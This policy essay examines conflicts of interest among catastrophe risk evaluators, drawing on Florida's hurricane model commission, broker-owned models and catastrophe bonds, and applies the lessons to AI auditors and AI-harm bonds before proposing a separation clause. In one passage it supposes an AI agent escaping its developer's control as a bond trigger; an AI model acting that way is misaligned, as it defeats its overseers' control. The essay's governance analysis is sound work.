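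This arrangement depends on having the other experts present. In January 2025 a statistician chaired the commission and an insurer's actuary was vice chair, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Commission Members* (2025). By November both seats were vacant, as were those for insurance finance, computing and meteorology. The state's chief financial officer fills all five, and the appointments end with that officer's term. A new officer took over in 2025, which probably explains the vacancies. The remaining seven members were just enough for a quorum, so one absence could have prevented a vote. Three of the seven ran or advised bodies that bear hurricane losses.

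A broker can own an accepted model. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology approved the model from Impact Forecasting, which is owned by the broker Aon, under the commission's 2019, 2021 and 2023 standards. In its latest review, the commission (2025) recorded that updates had raised the model's estimate of average yearly losses in the state by 20.1%. The reviewers asked why, as a broker's client would have good reason to do, and Impact Forecasting attributed the increase mainly to changes in the simulated hazard (12.7%) and in building damage (6.3%).

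The commission reviews the model rather than each use of it. A broker could enter poor property data into an accepted model, or favour the highest of several accepted results when advising on reinsurance. Florida's ban on adjusting models applies to rate filings, so it would not determine how much reinsurance a private insurer buys.

### A public model

Florida also paid universities to build a public hurricane loss model to compete with private ones. In 2006 the state's insurance commissioner complained that private models hid their assumptions, which made it hard to judge insurers' requests for higher rates. Insurance Journal put the cost of the public model at $2.7 million over four years. The International Hurricane Research Center's *Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model* describes the model as a "balance or check" on the private ones.

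The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model's developers publish its equations, assumptions and methods but keep the source code private, according to the model's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Outsiders can criticise the method but cannot fully reproduce the results. The insurance regulator uses the model as a baseline when it reviews rate requests and to test whether insurers could survive a major storm. The public model went through an on-site review like the private ones, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *FIU Professional Team Report* (2025).

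In 2025 the public model gave the third-highest statewide losses of six models. That middle position makes it a useful reference point but does not prove it right. Impact Forecasting, the broker's model, ranked fifth, again giving one of the lower estimates.

The public model's developers also compared its estimates with 66 actual losses, each for one insurer in one hurricane. Actual losses were higher than the estimates in 51% of cases and lower in 49%. This is some evidence against a consistent bias, but the count treats small and large errors alike, and it does not test the model on storms worse than any in the data.

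A similar commission for AI could review test methods, and its experts could run their own tests on any version of a model they chose. The UK AI Security Institute already provides a public second opinion on some models. But an AI commission could compare predictions with real outcomes only for common failures, whereas Florida's reviewers can compare each hurricane model with past storms.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI harm

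A ban on insuring the developer might miss a conflict that bonds would create. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, the developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium, and the investors' money would pay for the harm after a defined disaster.

The proposal assumes a 2% yearly expected loss and a coupon of 10% to 14% of the money raised. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is ambitious but conceivable, given that Artemis reported that cyber catastrophe bonds sold to large investors reached $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, up from $785 million a year earlier. Investors have also begun to take on the risk of deliberate harm. In 2026 AXA XL, an insurer, arranged $67.5 million of cover through what Artemis called the first US terrorism catastrophe bond, which the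 securities arm of the broker Guy Carpenter structured.

Evaluators would first help set the price of a developer's bond. A proposal in AI Frontiers would use a risk index, based partly on work by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, to raise the coupon for less safe developers. If a bond raises $100 million and a poor score adds up to four percentage points to the coupon, the best score saves the developer $4 million a year compared with the worst, several times what it might pay for an audit.

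An evaluator might later have to decide whether the disaster had happened, and a large payout can depend on that decision. Jamaica's storm bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl, which caused serious damage but did not meet the bond's measured threshold, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*. Hurricane Melissa met the threshold in October 2025, and the bond paid the full $150 million. A weather agency can measure a storm without knowing who owns the bond, but deciding whether an AI agent escaped its developer's control takes judgement, and the people deciding may have worked with the developer for years.

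The developer's interest also changes. It wants a mild finding while the evaluator is setting the coupon, but after a disaster it may want the evaluator to declare that the threshold has been met, so that investors pay the victims. The investors want the opposite. An evaluator that had given the developer a good score would have its own reason to hesitate, because declaring a catastrophe would make that score look wrong.

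Catastrophe bonds already depend on evaluators who serve both sides. Verisk's company brochure *Insurance-Linked Securities Practice* says that its staff help the client design a bond and help investors understand the risk. This can work when both sides want an accurate price before the sale, but it is riskier for an AI bond because there are too few past losses to check the estimate against.

One safeguard would be to use different evaluators for the score and the payout. Another, which AI Frontiers suggests, is to set the money aside when an agreed technical failure occurs but pay it only after a court confirms liability. Victims would have to wait longer, but no single evaluator could release the money. A bond could also pay when total losses across the industry pass a set amount, but developers would then all benefit from one company's disaster, which would weaken each company's reason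 to be careful.

### Four cases

The table shows how each design would apply to four firms. The broker runs a catastrophe model for an insurer and sells it reinsurance. The model firm licenses software to insurers, and a reinsurer owns 8% of its shares. The AI auditor's sister company insures the developer it audits. The bond evaluator owns none of the bond, but the developer pays the evaluator, whose finding determines the payout.

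| Design | Broker runs the model | Reinsurer owns 8% of the model firm | AI auditor's affiliate insures the developer | AI bond pays on the evaluator's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full bar | Bars it | Bars it only if the rule counts minority owners | Bars it if the rule counts affiliates | Allows it |
| Same-client bar | Bars it | Bars it only for shared clients, if the rule counts minority owners | Bars it if the rule counts affiliates | Allows it |
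| Bar on the buyer | Bars the purchase | Probably allows it | Bars the policy if the rule covers liability insurance and affiliates | Allows it |
| Internal wall | Allows it, with separate staff | Little effect | Allows it, with separate staff | Little effect |
| Shareholding limit | No effect | Bars it at 5%, allows it at 10% | Depends on whether the rule counts a common parent | No effect |
| Cooling-off period | Delays a change of role | No effect | Delays the audit after a policy ends | Delays staff moves to investors |
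| Disclosure | Reveals the commission | Reveals the stake | Reveals the policy | Reveals who pays |
| Third-party assignment and payment | Removes the insurer's choice of modeller | Helps only if the assigner checks owners | Helps only if the assigner checks affiliates | Removes the developer's choice and payment |
| Open checking, as in Florida | Checks the model, not the run | Checks the model | Limited by immature tests | A second evaluator can review the finding |

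None of the bars would apply to the bond evaluator, because it neither bears nor sells the risk. Its problem is the fee, so it needs an independent payer. But independent payment would do little about an 8% owner or an auditor's affiliate. A rule that used only one design would miss at least one of the four cases.

### Fewer evaluators, and more people with access

The most serious objection to separation is that there are too few good evaluators. Suppose eight firms can test a frontier model properly and four belong to insurance groups. A full bar leaves four firms to choose from. Under a same-client bar, if each of the four groups insures a different developer, every developer can still choose from seven firms. But if all four groups share the risk of one developer's policy, as insurers often do with large policies, that developer can choose from only four.

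Evaluators can be scarce even under a narrow rule, as in Texas, where only Aon bid to run the windstorm insurer's models. When too few firms bid, regulators could allow an exception and require a second evaluator to repeat part of the work. More firms might also bid if they knew a conflicted rival could not win the contract, though new bidders would take time to train.

A developer might reasonably object that if its insurer and auditor must be separate, two firms may want to examine an unreleased model, and either could leak the developer's secrets. The insurer could instead read the auditor's report and ask follow-up questions, so that only the auditor's staff use the model, though the insurer would lose some detail. If the insurer did need to visit, Florida's methods for protecting trade secrets would help, but hurricane reviewers visit for a few days, while the evaluators now working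 inside AI companies may stay for months.

Supporters of combined firms also point out that insurers learn from claims. An auditor that never sees claims may keep testing for failures that cost little and overlook costly ones. Florida shares this knowledge without combining the businesses. Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* requires property insurers to supply loss data for the public model within 30 days of a written request, and its *Fla. Stat. 627.06292* protects the identities of insurers and policyholders in reports on the data. AI insurers could pool claims in the same way, although a few large claims from a handful of developers would be hard to anonymize.

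Separation also adds a second fee. If a developer pays $40 million a year for its policy, a separate $1 million audit adds 2.5%. For a start-up that pays $200,000 to insure a customer-service agent, a separate $50,000 test would add 25%, which is much harder to bear. This is a good reason to limit a separation rule to large, rare harms, which are also the hardest for customers to check.

### Test results and rival insurers

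Keeping test results away from a sister company's underwriters would help other insurers compete. In the earlier example of ten developers with $500 million policies, an insurer that cannot tell the safer half from the riskier half charges everyone $5 million.

Now suppose the auditor's sister company knows which five developers are safer. It offers each of them a policy for $4 million, expecting to pay $2.5 million in claims and make $1.5 million. The other insurer is left with the five riskier developers. It collects $25 million from them and expects to pay $37.5 million, so it would soon raise its price or leave. If it left, the sister company would be the only insurer, and nobody would be able to question its estimates.

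The auditor could avoid this by giving every interested insurer the same report at the same time. Developers would probably object to sharing sensitive results so widely, but they could approve the recipients. Developers may also be more open with an auditor if they know its colleagues will not use an awkward admission to raise the premium.

Keeping the auditor and the insurer in separate firms provides another check. The insurer has good reason to question a report that looks too mild, because it will pay if the report is wrong. If the two belonged to the same group, complaining would embarrass both. The check is weaker when a report looks too severe, since the insurer might be glad to charge more.

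Greater public trust is less clearly a gain. People can verify that an auditor has no insurance business much more easily than they can verify its findings, but they may trust the auditor more than they should, particularly if the developer still chooses and pays it.

### A model clause

A clause aimed at the largest harms might read:

> An evaluator must not issue a finding for outsiders to rely on about a client's covered risk, or supply the model behind such a finding, if the evaluator, an affiliate or a 5% owner has a material stake in that risk or had one in the past 12 months.

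Each term needs a definition:

- **"An evaluator"** means any person or firm that estimates or tests a risk, including one that only runs another firm's software.
- **"Must not"** means that disclosure is no defence. The regulator could grant an exemption if fewer than three unconflicted firms bid, but would have to publish it, limit it to a year and have someone else repeat part of the work.
- **"Issue a finding"** covers an audit report, a loss estimate, a safety score or a decision that a bond should pay.
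- **"A client's"** makes this a same-client bar. It also leaves an insurer free to estimate its own losses for its regulator.
- **"Covered risk"** means a risk on a published list, such as storm losses that determine how much reinsurance an insurer must buy, or catastrophic harm from a frontier model. Boilers and small AI policies would stay off the list.
- **"Supply the model behind it"** prevents a broker from licensing its model to an independent firm that then runs it for the broker's own client.
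- **"For outsiders to rely on"** lets an insurer test a developer to set its own premium. Outsiders would not include reinsurers that share the same policy.
- **"An affiliate"** means any company that controls the evaluator, that the evaluator controls, or that has the same ultimate owner, whether directly or through other companies.
- **"A 5% owner"** includes several owners acting together, and anyone with a board seat or a veto.
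- **"Has"** includes an option to acquire a stake and active negotiations to buy one.
- **"Material stake"** means any policy, reinsurance, commission, security or other contract, apart from the evaluation fee, on which the holder could gain or lose more than that fee because of the finding or the harm.
- **"In the past 12 months"** is the cooling-off period. It stops a firm from cancelling a policy on Monday and starting the audit on Tuesday.

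Comparing the stake with the evaluation fee would catch a commission that is trivial to a large broker but several times the audit fee, which a limit based on the group's size could miss. An employee's $20,000 holding in a pension fund would not count.

The clause would bar the broker from running the model for an insurer that buys reinsurance through it. The model firm would have to stop supplying insurers that its 8% shareholder reinsures. Since a large reinsurer covers so many insurers, the shareholder would probably have to cut its stake below 5% and give up any board seat. The AI auditor would have to turn down the developer. The bond evaluator would satisfy the clause, so a bond would need a further rule requiring investors and the developer to fund the evaluator jointly and a neutral body to appoint it.

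To prove compliance, the evaluator would sign a yearly statement listing its owners, affiliates and relevant contracts. The client's insurance broker would separately give the regulator a confidential list of the insurers and reinsurers behind each policy, and the regulator could compare the two. If the evaluator broke the rule, the client could not use the finding to meet any legal requirement. This would give the client a reason to ask about conflicts before hiring the evaluator.
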